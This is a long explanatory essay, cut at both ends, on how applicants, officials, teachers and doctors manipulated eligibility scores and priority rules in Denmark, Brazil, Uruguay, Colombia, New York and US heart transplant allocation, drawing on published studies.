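The evidence of a real response is weaker. In households that had asked for a new interview, more women went on to have registered jobs. This increase was statistically significant only where the request had failed, and McConnell and Millán-Quijano infer that a successful request discourages women from taking such jobs. However, the estimated increases in the share of women who had a registered job at least once were 47 percentage points after a failed request and 32 points after a successful one. Both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them is little evidence of such an effect.

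### Addresses and households on paper

Danish pupils could change their registered address online without moving house. They apply to high school at about 15 or 16 by listing up to five schools before 1 March. Until 2011, when more pupils put a school first than it had places for, a regional committee followed vague instructions on whom to admit. From 2012 the committee had to rank applicants by travel time from home, and from 2017 by distance. Under these rules, a pupil whose grandmother lived next to a popular school could move up the list by registering at the grandmother's flat.

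*Playing the system* (Bjerre-Nielsen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) uses the records of 147,903 applicants from 2009 to 2017 to compare municipalities where demand for high schools was strongest with the rest of Denmark, before and after the new rule. In the high-demand areas, the share of pupils who changed address alone in the five months before the deadline rose by 0.6 percentage points, from about 0.6%. Moves by whole households did not increase. About half of the additional changes were to an address where a relative already lived.

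The researchers followed address changes until August and found that the additional ones would not otherwise have happened, so pupils were not just bringing forward moves they would have made anyway before the start of school. The increase was 0.9 points among pupils from the richer half of families in their municipality, compared with 0.3 points in the poorer half. It was 1.9 points among the fifth of applicants who lived furthest from their first-choice school. At some schools, more than one pupil in ten seems to have changed address because of the rule.

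Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues used a later change in Copenhagen to test whether pupils had really moved. From 2018, the municipality wrote to parents when a child registered a move alone, asked for evidence such as a lease or proof of moving expenses, and kept the old address in force until the parents had justified the move. Address changes by pupils alone in the capital area then fell by 0.8 percentage points relative to the control areas, enough to cancel the earlier rise. Most of the additional moves were therefore probably misreporting. The researchers say at one point that the response was "purely due to manipulation", which is a little too strong, because a demand for documents can also discourage a pupil who really wants to live with an aunt.

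Before 2018, a pupil risked little by trying to register a false address. Doing so could lead to a fine and affect the family's taxes and benefits, but if the municipality merely rejected the change, there was no further penalty. In surveys of applicants in 2020 and 2021, about 13% said they had considered changing address to get into their preferred school. Of those in the 2021 survey who had considered it, 22% mentioned fear of getting caught as a reason not to, and 16% had no other place to register. At most a fifth of applicants replied to either survey, so these percentages are rough.

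Each pupil who got a place by using a false address took it from someone else. Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues estimated how many of the pupils who did not enrol in their first-choice school had lost out in this way. These pupils lived closer to the school than the successful applicant's old home, but further away than the new address. The researchers could not identify individual false moves, so they estimated the probability that a move was false from the pupil's sex and the parents' income and education. The probability was about 70% for boys whose parents were above the median on both income and education, and 6% for boys whose parents were below it on both. Over 150 simulated draws, an average of 26% of the pupils who missed their first choice had lost out to someone with a false address.

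According to the paper's abstract, more than 25% of these pupils would have been offered a place if nobody had manipulated an address, but that doesn't follow. Suppose one pupil registers at an aunt's flat and takes the last place at a school, and four rejected pupils live closer to the school than the first pupil really does. All four have been unfairly outranked, but only one of them could have had the place.

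A second simulation dealt with this problem by putting the suspected movers back at their old addresses and allocating all the places again. The pupils who moved up to a school they preferred gained classmates whose earlier grades were modestly higher, by 0.19 standard deviations. Their parents earned about 7% less than the parents of the pupils who lost places, and Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues conclude that manipulation harms pupils from lower-income families. But the parents of the pupils who moved up also earned about 12% more than the parents of pupils whom manipulation did not affect. The competition for popular schools was largely among fairly well-off families, and the richest of them tended to win.

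Applicants can also misreport who lives with them. In 2022, Brazil's main cash transfer, then called Auxílio Brasil, paid every qualifying family the same minimum regardless of its size, and from August this was 600 reais a month. A couple who registered together received 600 reais, but they could receive 1,200 if they registered as two people living alone. The number of one-person households in the programme surged. In 2023 a new government reviewed the register and removed many of these households.

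Neither the surge nor the clean-up measures how many of these households were false. A flat minimum also gave people who really lived alone a much better reason to apply, since earlier payments had depended more on the number of children. Some couples may have separated, or grown-up children moved out, because two homes had become easier to afford. A review can remove someone who lives alone but can't prove it or misses an appointment. The rule rewarded dividing a household, which is easy to record in a register and hard to disprove without visiting the home. Even a visitor may struggle to tell whether two adults at one address share a household.

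### Leaving the payroll in Uruguay

Wages are harder to hide than livestock when an employer reports them to the state, but workers can still keep them out of the record by working off the books. Vilá, Bergolo and Cruces (2026), in *Enforcement Spillovers and the Efficiency Costs of Means-Tested Transfers*, studied Uruguay in a period when about a fifth of its workers did so. They examined AFAM-PE, a cash benefit for low-income families with children that reached 44% of the country's children in 2018. Families first have to pass a proxy means test. The authorities then compare each household's registered earnings and pensions with an income limit every month, and a household above the limit can lose the whole payment. The monthly check does not cover informal earnings.

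Few families knew about the income limit. In a survey, 61% of beneficiaries were aware of the school and health requirements, but only 9% knew of any others. The government suspended payments without warning and did not clearly explain why. In *When benefit sanctions spread through the workplace*, a short account for IZA World of Labor, the three economists say that a suspension revealed to many families "a rule they had not known existed". They wanted to know whether the news also reached the families' coworkers.

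Vilá and colleagues began with beneficiaries whose household income came close to the limit for the first time. Whether a family ends up slightly above or below the limit is largely luck, but being above it raised the chance of suspension by about 50 percentage points. They then followed 8,568 coworkers who also received the benefit and whose own incomes were well below the limit. If coworkers of people just above the limit behaved differently from those of people just below it, the likely cause was the suspension.

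Six months later, the coworkers of people just above the limit had 20% lower registered earnings. Not everyone above the limit lost the benefit, so the implied effect of an actual suspension is larger, about a third of earnings. Nearly all of the fall came from people who left the payroll, since those who stayed earned about as much as before. The effect appeared within two months and was still there after a year.

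The evidence that coworkers learned from each other is indirect but fairly persuasive. The response was strongest in small firms and between people with similar backgrounds. It was nearly three times as large when the suspended worker had contacted the programme's support service, and so had probably learned why they were suspended. Colleagues who did not receive the benefit showed no significant change, so layoffs are unlikely to explain the response.

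Most of those who left the payroll seem to have kept working. In a smaller sample matched to survey data, informal employment rose by 16 percentage points, while the change in the share of people without any work was smaller and not statistically significant. This evidence is only suggestive, because the survey could not follow individuals from one job to another. If they did keep working, the response was partly misreporting, because they still earned wages that were no longer recorded. But workers who moved off the books also gave up their rights to the health insurance, unemployment insurance and pension that come with registered work in Uruguay, in order to protect a benefit for the children.

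The suspended workers reacted differently. Three months after the event, people just above the limit had 13% lower registered earnings than people just below it, which implies a fall of roughly a third for those who lost the benefit. They mainly reported lower pay from jobs they kept. Vilá and colleagues suggest that these workers were close enough to the limit to get the benefit back without giving up the job. Their coworkers knew only that registered pay could make them lose the benefit, not how much was safe, so leaving the payroll altogether may have seemed safest.

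These reactions make the programme considerably more expensive for what it achieves. Vilá and colleagues value the average monthly payment, 1,358 Uruguayan pesos, at the same amount to the family. The suspended worker's registered pay falls by 3,757 pesos, which costs the state about 1,202 in payroll taxes at a rate of 32%. Families therefore receive

1,358 / (1,358 + 1,202) = 0.53

pesos of value for each peso of net public spending. There are also 1.67 exposed coworkers for every suspended worker, on average, and their lower registered pay costs another 1,765 pesos in taxes. Some of them keep benefits that they would otherwise have lost, which adds 317 pesos to both the value and the cost:

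(1,358 + 317) / (1,358 + 1,202 + 1,765 + 317) = 0.36

Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.33 to 0.98 for the first and 0.22 to 0.60 for the second. The calculation also combines the suspended workers' response after three months with the coworkers' response after six. When both responses are measured after six months, counting the coworkers still lowers the result considerably, from 0.67 to 0.41. The calculation leaves out any long-term benefit to the children, which could be the most important effect of such a programme.

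### Gaming around an earnings limit

Economists often look for gaming at an earnings limit by checking for *bunching*, an unusual pile-up of cases on the rewarded side of the limit. If people knew they would lose a benefit by earning 801, we would expect many to earn 799. Vilá and colleagues found no such pile-up in Uruguay, where household incomes were spread smoothly across the limit. The authorities disclosed neither the limit nor the exact formula for household income, so families did not know exactly what income to aim for.

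The absence of bunching supported the researchers' assumption that luck decided who landed just above the limit. But it does not rule out gaming, because registered earnings fell by a fifth among people nowhere near the limit. Keeping the limit secret prevented small, exact adjustments to registered earnings and may have encouraged larger, cruder ones. Publishing it could let workers stay on the payroll at slightly lower pay, but would also tell many more people that registered pay affects the benefit. Vilá and colleagues point out this risk and recommend testing clearer communication before relying on it.

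In Georgia, the agency automatically interviewed a family on benefits again if its monthly earned income rose by more than 175 lari. In 93% of households the change in income stayed within this threshold, which McConnell and Millán-Quijano interpret as a sign that families planned their work around it. But 175 lari was about 60% of the average household's income, so most poor families probably wouldn't have had such a large rise anyway. A cluster of increases just under 175 lari would be better evidence than the share of families below the threshold.

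### Cheap to change and hard to check

In all these cases, people mostly changed things that were easy to change and hard for officials to check. Indonesian households denied having televisions but did not underreport their rooms, and Georgian families lost animals but kept their land. Officials in Copenhagen needed only a few questions to stop most of the address changes, because a false address was easy to register but hard to document.

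Even when an item is easy to hide, families also have to believe that it counts. A SIM card is even easier to hide than a television, but the Indonesian question about SIM cards made no difference. The average household had two, so people may not have thought that admitting to one would make them look rich. Uruguayan workers could have moved off the books at any time, but they did so in larger numbers only after they learned from a colleague's suspension that registered pay mattered.

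How easily applicants can change what a programme measures also depends on their circumstances. A Danish pupil needs a relative or friend near the right school, and a Georgian family needs animals to move and somewhere to take them. A Uruguayan worker with a secure job and a growing pension would lose a lot by leaving the payroll, and Vilá and colleagues found stronger responses among coworkers with weaker ties to formal work. Two families with the same need can therefore end up with different scores because only one has a relative who can take its animals.

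## Officials and teachers who alter scores

Officials can often alter a score more easily than applicants can. A Georgian family that wanted to hide a cow had to find somewhere to put it, but a clerk typing up the interview could leave the cow out of the record by omitting one answer. Officials and teachers don't receive the benefit themselves, but they may alter scores in return for bribes or out of sympathy. A mayor may also want the votes of families who qualify, and a head teacher may have a pass rate to reach.

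Altering a score is usually easier for a gatekeeper than for an applicant. Most applicants have to guess how the formula works, and they learn little from one interview every few years. A gatekeeper may have the formula on the desk and handle hundreds of cases, so a trick that works once will work again. If a clerk spends ten hours finding a set of answers that qualifies and one minute entering it, the first false file takes just over ten hours, but a thousand files average about a minute and a half each. The families don't have to change anything at home and may not know that their answers were altered. By contrast, a doctor who moves a patient up a transplant list by choosing a stronger treatment has to change the patient's care. The clerk's main risk is that someone will notice that so many files have the same answers.

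### Colombia's poverty score

In the mid-1990s, Colombia began choosing people for social programmes with a proxy means test called the Sisbén. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million people whom municipalities interviewed in urban areas between 1994 and 2003. Each family received a score from 0 (poorest) to 100 (least poor). Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised public health insurance, the main benefit tied to the score in those years.

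The formula added up points for about 24 answers on schooling, housing, utilities, income and household make-up. According to the weights reproduced in Camacho and Conover's web appendix, a dirt floor added no points, a cement floor added 3.7, and owning one to three basic appliances added 2.1. An official who changed cement to dirt and deleted the appliances could therefore lower a family's score from 52 to just over 46, which was below the threshold.

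The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the program that calculated the scores. The municipalities decided when to hold the interviews, sent interviewers door to door in the poorer neighbourhoods, and processed the answers.

### Interviews before elections, altered answers afterwards

At first, many Colombians thought that an interview was enough to qualify them for benefits. Local politicians could please voters by interviewing more of them, and the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the one in 1997. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since an interview held just before an election can still produce an accurate score.

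Sometime after July 1997, the National Planning Department (DNP) explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet. From 1998, the number of people at each score dropped abruptly just above 47. The drop was more than ten times as large that year as in any earlier year, and it had nearly doubled by 2001. The surges in interviews before elections disappeared at about the same time.

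Camacho and Conover explain the switch with a model of a mayor who can win votes in two ways. The mayor chooses n, the share of interviews to hold before the election, and p, the share of people above the threshold whose scores to lower. F is the share of the population that really falls below the threshold. The constants η and c set how quickly the costs of timing interviews and of cheating rise. The mayor's best choices then satisfy

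p / n = (η / c) × (1 − F) / F

If half the population is below the threshold and c is ten times η, p is a tenth of n. If the pamphlet makes cheating so much easier that c falls to η, p equals n. Easier cheating doesn't explain why the surges in interviewing stopped, because n does not depend on c in this model. The explanation for that is that voters had gradually learned that an interview was worth little without a low score.

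Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers to find out how officials had changed them. Most of the recalculated scores matched the recorded ones, so officials had generally not typed over the final number. Exceptions included four municipalities in one state, which had whole-number scores that the formula could not produce. Elsewhere, the false information had to be in the answers.

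They then looked for families whose points in all four parts of the formula matched those of another family interviewed in the same municipality and month. In the places and months where such matches were most common, they identified about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% had scores below 47, compared with about half of the people in a national household survey from 1993. Municipalities had interviewed 91% of the 415,000 after 1997.

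The 91% is less striking than it looks, since about six of the ten years of interviewing came after 1997. Families in the same poor settlement may also live so similarly that they get the same score honestly. But that could hardly explain one municipality's records, in which about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods were interviewed on a single day and all scored 31. The records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions for all of them, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person.

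Newspapers reported that politicians were offering places in the Sisbén in exchange for votes. A secret ballot makes such a bargain hard to enforce. But families had to be interviewed, get a card and then enrol for the insurance, and officials could delay the later steps if they doubted a family's loyalty. Mayors could not stand for immediate re-election, but they could help their party's candidate or run for another post later.

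If officials were altering scores to win votes, they had most to gain where a few votes could decide the result. Camacho and Conover found that the break at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been close. Where the race was one standard deviation closer, the break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger. This held for interviews in the six months before an election, but not for those in the six months before that or in the same months a year earlier. The timing fits vote-seeking well, although the main estimate is based on only 132 observations. The break was also smaller, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, where more people read a national newspaper or where there were more community organisations to watch the mayor.

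### Could the break have another cause?

A formula can produce more combinations of answers on one side of a threshold than on the other. To check for this, Camacho and Conover counted how many of the about 16 billion possible combinations produce each score, and found no jump at the threshold of 47.

Colombia also had a severe recession in 1999, which must have made some families poorer. Camacho and Conover therefore applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where a low score brought no benefits. In all three years, the scores were spread smoothly across the cutoff of 47. The 2003 survey scores differed greatly from those in the Sisbén records, even though both were meant to describe the same kind of urban population.

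The break in the distribution of scores at 47 probably did not arise because municipalities had become better at finding the poor. The number of interviews in poorer and richer neighbourhoods stayed roughly constant within municipalities, apart from the election peaks, and the municipalities that interviewed later were not poorer. A shift towards poorer families would in any case move the whole distribution to the left, and would be unlikely to cut it off at exactly 47.

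These checks are strong evidence that people manipulated the scores, but weaker evidence of who did it. Once officials knew the formula, an interviewer could have sold the right answers to a family, or a family could have got them from a friend at the town hall. Either would also have produced a break at 47 from 1998. Camacho and Conover accept that some families lied, and mention stories of people who hid assets or borrowed children. Their evidence for central organisation is strongest in the places with mass-produced answers.

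By their rough estimate, about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. This cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

### Taking the calculation away from municipalities

The government responded with a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and it restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities. The DNP also began to combine the local files into one national database. This second Sisbén counted the official grade of a family's neighbourhood, known as its stratum. *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a planning document from the national council for economic and social policy (CONPES), reports that residents soon began asking interviewers to record a lower stratum. The DNP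 noticed this quickly because of the new national database.

The third version, in use from 2011, left out the stratum. But municipalities could still calculate a preliminary score before the DNP published the official one, so local staff and residents could find out which answers lowered it. By the end of 2015, the number of people with scores below 30, low enough for almost every national programme, had grown by an average of 13% a year, while the register as a whole had grown by 4.4% a year. One category of housing made up at most 7% of homes in surveys but 24% to 43% of those in the register, depending on the area. When one family reported living in a single room instead of a house, with no other change to its file, its score fell from 12 to 5.1.

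The register would have become less accurate even without gaming. The information on nearly three-quarters of the people in it was at least five years old, and the formula's weights came from the 2005 census.

The fourth version took effect in March 2021, according to DNP (2021). It estimates a household's capacity to earn income as well as its living conditions. According to slides published by CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America, interviewers record the answers and the home's location digitally, and officials can update some answers from administrative records. The Sisbén also feeds into a wider Social Registry of Households, which DNP says links 43 national databases. Unlike the Sisbén, that registry includes all citizens and residents, according to the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB).

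Colombia is replacing the Sisbén with a Universal Income Registry, which is meant to classify people by their actual incomes. The change began in Bogotá on 1 July 2026. Trujillo Velásquez (2026), in *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*, reported that the new registry would compare information from 47 public bodies. The change was still under way in early October, according to Ojeda (2026), in *Sisbén*. A town hall can't easily rewrite a wage record that another agency holds. But wage records don't cover informal earnings, so the new registry may do more to stop gaming by officials than by applicants, who can still work off the books, as some Uruguayans did.

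### Regraded exams in New York

Until 2012, teachers in New York usually marked the final exams of pupils at their own school. These Regents exams are scored from 0 to 100, and pupils had to pass five core subjects to graduate. A score of 65 in each earned a standard diploma, while 55 was at first enough for a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out.

The state required schools to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, and head teachers could order a second marking for scores between 50 and 54. The rule was meant to improve accuracy, but it applied only to papers that had narrowly failed, so teachers had a reason to look for missing points but not for points given by mistake.

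Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million core exams that pupils in New York City took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks to estimate how many pupils would have received each score if teachers had not intervened. They estimated that teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short of a pass mark, or about 6% of all exams. Writing for Stanford University about the team's earlier work, Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were 14 times as likely to score 65 as 64 in history, and five times as likely in English.

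Pupils could not have aimed for 65 so precisely, because only the markers had the chart that converted raw points into final scores. Honest correction of mistakes does not explain the pattern either. In maths and science, where teachers could add points in small steps, nearly all the surplus papers scored exactly 55 or 65. In English, one more point for an essay typically raised the final score by four, so a paper on 61 needed one extra point to pass and a paper on 60 needed two. If teachers had only been correcting mistakes, some papers would have moved from 60 to 64 and stayed there. Dee and colleagues found no sign of this, and scores of 64 were if anything especially rare. Teachers seem to have added a point when it was enough for a pass and otherwise left the score unchanged.

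The Wall Street Journal exposed the practice in February 2011, and in May the state banned schools from re-scoring papers. By then 65 was the only pass mark that mattered for most pupils. The table shows what share of borderline scores at that mark teachers raised, according to Dee and colleagues. It separates schools that joined a trial of central marking in 2012 from those that did not.

| June exams | Trial schools | Other schools |
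|---|---:|---:|
| 2010, before the ban | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |

In 2013, all the city's high schools had their papers marked at central sites by teachers from other schools, and the manipulation disappeared. The ban had already achieved most of the reduction, but some teachers evidently continued to raise scores on the first marking. No school tried central marking without the ban, so it is unclear whether central marking alone would have been enough.

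### What happened to the pupils

Dee and colleagues used the reforms to estimate how raising a pupil's score affected graduation. They compared pupils near the pass mark before and after 2011, and used pupils who scored safely above it to account for other changes over those years. A raised score increased the chance of graduating within four years by 16.7 percentage points. The effect was nearly as large after six years, so raised scores did more than help pupils graduate sooner.

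Most of the pupils who failed because of the reforms ended up with the same result they would have had otherwise. About half retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with a standard diploma, and about 23% would not have graduated either way. About 17% never passed and missed out on a diploma that they would have received with a raised score. The remaining 10% or so seem to have benefited from failing, because they studied the subject again and then took the courses required for an advanced diploma.

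The reduction in advanced coursework was concentrated in maths, where a pupil who barely passes algebra may struggle with the next course. This result is the least certain, with an estimated reduction of 9.8 percentage points from a raised score and a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. The effect on graduation is estimated much more precisely, and Dee and colleagues calculate that the manipulation produced about 1,000 additional graduates a year in the city.

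### Votes and sympathy

New York's teachers did not seem to raise scores in response to official rewards. They raised about 60% of borderline scores in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city governments began to judge schools by exam results, and about 42% in the years after both systems were in place. Schools with poor official grades manipulated scores about as often as schools with good ones. In an experiment that paid some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets, teachers at those schools raised 41% of borderline scores, compared with 44% at schools without the bonus.

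Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of failing. They inferred this largely by ruling out other motives, and they did not know which teacher had marked which paper. A teacher might also have wanted to avoid an angry parent or another term with the same pupil. But some evidence suggests that teachers used personal judgement. Manipulation rates persisted over time mainly where the same teachers stayed at the school. Teachers were less likely to raise a borderline score for pupils with many absences or a record of bad behaviour. They were also less likely to do so for Black and Hispanic pupils, partly because of differences between schools.

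Teachers elsewhere have responded to rewards. Jacob and Levitt's study of Chicago, cited by Dee and colleagues, found cheating in about 5% of elementary school classrooms, and the frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Sympathy was probably easier to act on in New York than in Colombia because raising one pupil's score did not take a place from another. In Colombia, money spent insuring a family with a false score could not be spent on a poorer one.

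The gatekeepers' motives also help to explain how far they moved the scores. New York's teachers generally added only the few points that a particular pupil needed, and they rarely changed an essay mark twice. A Colombian official who wanted votes had no reason to prefer families whose real scores were close to 47, since the same false answers would give any family a score of 31.

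## Doctors whose treatment choices set a patient's place on a transplant list

Transplant doctors can move a patient up the waiting list by changing the patient's treatment, because allocation rules often use treatment as a proxy for urgency. Doctors normally keep the most aggressive treatments for the sickest patients, so someone on a heart pump is probably in more danger than someone on tablets. But if a pump also gets the patient a new heart sooner, the doctor has a second reason to use it. The hospital's records may then be accurate, unlike the exam marks that New York teachers raised, but the patient may face the risks of an unnecessary device.

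The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. Its 2018 ethics paper, *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, describes some of the physical harm that treatments chosen to raise a patient's priority can cause. Inotropes, drugs that make the heart contract more strongly, can cause dangerous heart rhythms when given continuously. Long periods on a ventilator can lead to pneumonia. When a catheter in the pulmonary artery began to count towards priority for a heart, doctors quickly used more of them. Some patients' blood vessels became too damaged for another catheter, and hospitals then cited the damage as a reason to give those patients top priority.

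A doctor who cares only about their own patient may still be right to escalate treatment. Suppose a patient who is stable on drugs has a 10% chance of dying before a heart arrives. A pump would move the patient up the list, and the shorter wait would cut that risk to 3%, but the pump itself has a 2% chance of killing the patient. The total risk falls to about 5%. If every doctor does this, nobody moves up the list, and each patient faces a risk of about 12%. OPTN notes in its paper that doctors may feel compelled to escalate because they believe others are doing it, and that nobody has measured how common the practice is.

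### The heart tiers of October 2018

Until October 2018, adults waiting for a heart were placed in tier 1A, 1B or 2. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* (Quader, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes who belonged in each. Tier 1A was for patients on temporary pumps, patients on inotropes with continuous monitoring, and patients with complications from an implanted pump. Tier 1B was for stable patients with an implanted pump or a drug infusion, and tier 2 was for everyone else. Doctors had once expected tier 1A patients to live less than a week without a transplant, but the tier had become very mixed, and by the time of the ethics paper some were waiting 6 to 12 months.

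OPTN replaced the three tiers with six. The table gives the main ways for an adult to qualify, as listed in OPTN's *Policy 6*.

| Status | Main ways to qualify |
|---|---|
| 1 | ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs; certain pumps that support both sides of the heart and keep the patient in hospital; a pump together with life-threatening heart rhythms |
| 2 | A balloon pump or another temporary pump inserted through a blood vessel; a total artificial heart; a failing implanted pump; repeated dangerous heart rhythms |
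| 3 | Several inotropes or one at a high dose, with monitoring; an implanted pump with a complication such as a clot or an infection; an implanted pump for any 30 days that the hospital chooses |
| 4 | An implanted pump without complications; inotropes without continuous monitoring; certain other heart diseases |
| 5 | Waiting for another organ as well |
| 6 | All other patients who are suitable for a transplant |

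A balloon pump is a catheter with a balloon that inflates and deflates inside the aorta to help the heart pump blood. To stop hospitals from using one just to reach status 2, the policy requires evidence of cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood for the body's organs. Three readings must meet set limits within one 24-hour period during the week before doctors insert the pump. The upper blood pressure figure must be below 90, and the pressure of blood backing up in the lungs must be above 15. The cardiac index, which is the heart's output relative to body size, must be below 1.8, or below 2.0 if the patient is on inotropes. In an emergency, other evidence such as resuscitation can replace these readings. After 14 days, the patient drops to status 3 unless the hospital shows that it tried and failed to take the patient off the pump and that an implanted pump is unsuitable.

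These tests do little to separate status 2 from status 3. For example, a monitored hospital patient with a blood pressure of 85, a cardiac index of 1.7 and a lung reading of 20 qualifies for status 3 if the doctor gives a high dose of an inotrope, but for status 2 if the doctor uses a balloon pump.

Patients at status 2 wait much less time for a heart than patients at status 3. *Changes to Adult Heart Allocation Improve Candidate Stratification*, by Bradbrook, Lindblad and colleagues, reports 1,891 transplants per 100 patient-years at status 2 and 305 at status 3. At constant rates, these figures imply average waits of about 19 and 120 days. The two groups differ in other ways too, so a balloon pump would not necessarily shorten an individual patient's wait by 100 days, but a doctor could reasonably expect it to shorten the wait a lot.

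In 2016, before the policy took effect, people commenting on the plans warned OPTN that hospitals would use balloon pumps to gain priority (Carmack 2023, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*, a briefing for OPTN's board). OPTN's committee tightened the conditions but kept the pump in status 2, because patients who had one were dying about as often as others in that tier. Those death rates came from a period when a patient could reach the top tier with inotropes and a monitor, so doctors had less reason to use a balloon pump to gain priority.

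### More pumps than forecast

Ran, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy*, used earlier practice to estimate that 7.0% of candidates would be in the top two tiers. The actual share was 25.5%. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found more high-priority listings than expected at 91 of 96 transplant centres, with the excess ranging from about 5 to 50 percentage points. Cascino, Skeans and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of High-Urgency Listing and Regional Variation*, found only 13.4% of listings in the top two tiers. The two counts may not cover the same months or patients, but even the lower one is nearly twice the forecast.

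Balloon pumps were part of the increase. Carmack reports that 13% of patients had one at transplant before the change, and nearly 40% had one after it. The comparison exaggerates how much treatment changed, because the new tiers also moved patients with balloon pumps ahead of many others. If 10% of patients on a list have pumps and are four times as likely as the rest to get a heart, they will receive 31% of the hearts even if doctors use no more pumps than before.

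Figures for patients joining the list avoid this problem. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared the first months of the new policy with the same months a year earlier. The share of new listings with a balloon pump rose by 4 percentage points, and the share with low-dose inotropes fell by 18 points. Use of some kinds of temporary pump increased up to fivefold, according to the University of Michigan's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?* Jessica Golbus, who led that research, said the increase "may reflect gaming of the system". The increase was greater among men, which could put women at a disadvantage.

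Balloon pumps are cheaper and easier to insert than most alternatives. When OPTN's committee looked for ways to stop their overuse, it left the rules for total artificial hearts alone because it thought the surgery was too invasive for anyone to choose just to gain priority. In the earlier model's terms, the gaming cost is too high. But the doctor who chooses the treatment bears little of that cost, so it deters gaming only if the doctor gives enough weight to the patient's risk.

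In December 2023 the committee asked OPTN's board to require that hospitals try inotropes before using a balloon pump or a similar device, except in emergencies. Between 65% and 83% of 2,206 earlier status 2 listings with a balloon pump would have failed this test, depending on which records the analysts used. The old rule had not asked doctors to try inotropes first or to report their use, so these percentages do not measure gaming. Some patients can't tolerate inotropes, and after public comments the committee added a way to qualify for those who developed a dangerous heart rhythm while taking them.

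The committee decided not to specify how long a doctor must try the drugs. A doctor determined to use a balloon pump could therefore give the drugs briefly before turning to the pump, as long as the patient still had the required readings. This would expose the patient to the risks of both treatments.

### Priority by exception

A hospital can also request an exception to list a patient in a higher tier than the standard criteria allow. Its doctor has to argue that the patient's urgency and likely benefit are comparable to those of others in that tier. For the top three tiers, the patient must be in hospital but doesn't need a pump, so an exception can raise a patient's priority without the physical risk of a device. Parker and colleagues found that the share of listings by exception rose by 12 percentage points in the first months of the new policy, three times as much as the share with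 balloon pumps.

Exceptions have grown to about 30% to 40% of listings, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026), although OPTN had hoped that more tiers would make them rarer. They are even more common in the top tiers, making up over 60% of status 1 assignments and more than half of status 2 assignments, according to OPTN's summary of a July 2025 committee meeting (OPTN, 2025).

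Narang, Cascino and colleagues (2026) found in *Variability in Status 1 Exception Practices and Candidate Outcomes* that status 1 grew from 7.1% of listings in 2018 to 14.4% in 2024, while status 1 exceptions grew from 2.3% to 9.8%. The share listed at status 1 without an exception therefore went from 4.8% to 4.6%, so exceptions account for all of the growth. Candidates with exceptions received hearts about as quickly as others at status 1, but their risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant was 31% lower. This suggests that many needed a heart less urgently than the patients they were competing with.

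A patient moves to the higher tier as soon as the hospital submits the request. A regional review board typically receives the request three days later and then votes. If the board refuses, the hospital can appeal to the board and then to OPTN's committee, and the patient keeps the higher tier during the appeals. Ahn and colleagues examined 32,714 requests between October 2018 and May 2025 and found that the boards had approved 96.9%. Such a high approval rate gives hospitals little reason to hold back a weak request, although it could also mean that they ask only when they have a good case.

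The requests concerned 11,508 patients, of whom 3,007 (26.1%) received a heart before the board received the paperwork. The records do not give the dates of the boards' decisions. If each board had decided three days after receiving a request, about 43% of the patients would have had a transplant before the decision.

Boards later refused the requests of 174 patients who had already received a heart. Most of these patients had been at status 1 or 2. Ahn and colleagues estimate that, of the 86 at status 2, 43 belonged in status 4 and 24 in status 6. They could trace the allocation of 163 of the hearts, and calculated that OPTN could have offered them to 11,374 other candidates first. That is an average of about 70 candidates per heart, only one of whom could have received it. Within six weeks, 163 of the candidates passed over had died or become too ill for a transplant, but most of them would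 not have been next in line.

Reviewing requests afterwards may have been meant to protect patients who could die while a board deliberated. Ahn and colleagues reply that only 1.1% of patients died or became too ill while their requests were pending. That figure could understate the risk of advance review, because the patients already had the higher priority during those days and more than a quarter received a heart. Some would have waited longer if review had come first. Experience with livers is more reassuring. Since 2019 a national board has reviewed certain liver exceptions before granting them, and Ahn and colleagues cite evidence that decisions became faster and approvals less common, with no effect on deaths on the waiting list.

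A hospital that transplants a patient whose exception the board later refuses may face an investigation, but no public data show whether any of the 174 cases led to one. In August 2025, committee members complained that hospitals faced no consequences for misusing exceptions, according to OPTN (2025). They discussed reviewing exceptions in advance, creating a single national board for adults and limiting how long an exception could last. Reform was still being planned that December, when the agenda in OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee* (2025) included just over an hour for it.

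### The justification that almost disappeared

Hospitals also have to renew a patient's tier when it expires. From 27 October 2022, OPTN made clear that many patients with implanted pumps had to keep meeting the original conditions to stay at status 3. Kian and Lindblad's *Amend Adult Heart Status Extension Requirements Two-Year Monitoring Report* (2025) compared the two years before the change with the two years after. Renewals for pump thrombosis, a clot in the pump, fell most sharply, from 699 forms to 3. Renewals for erythema, an infection with redness around the pump's cable, increased.

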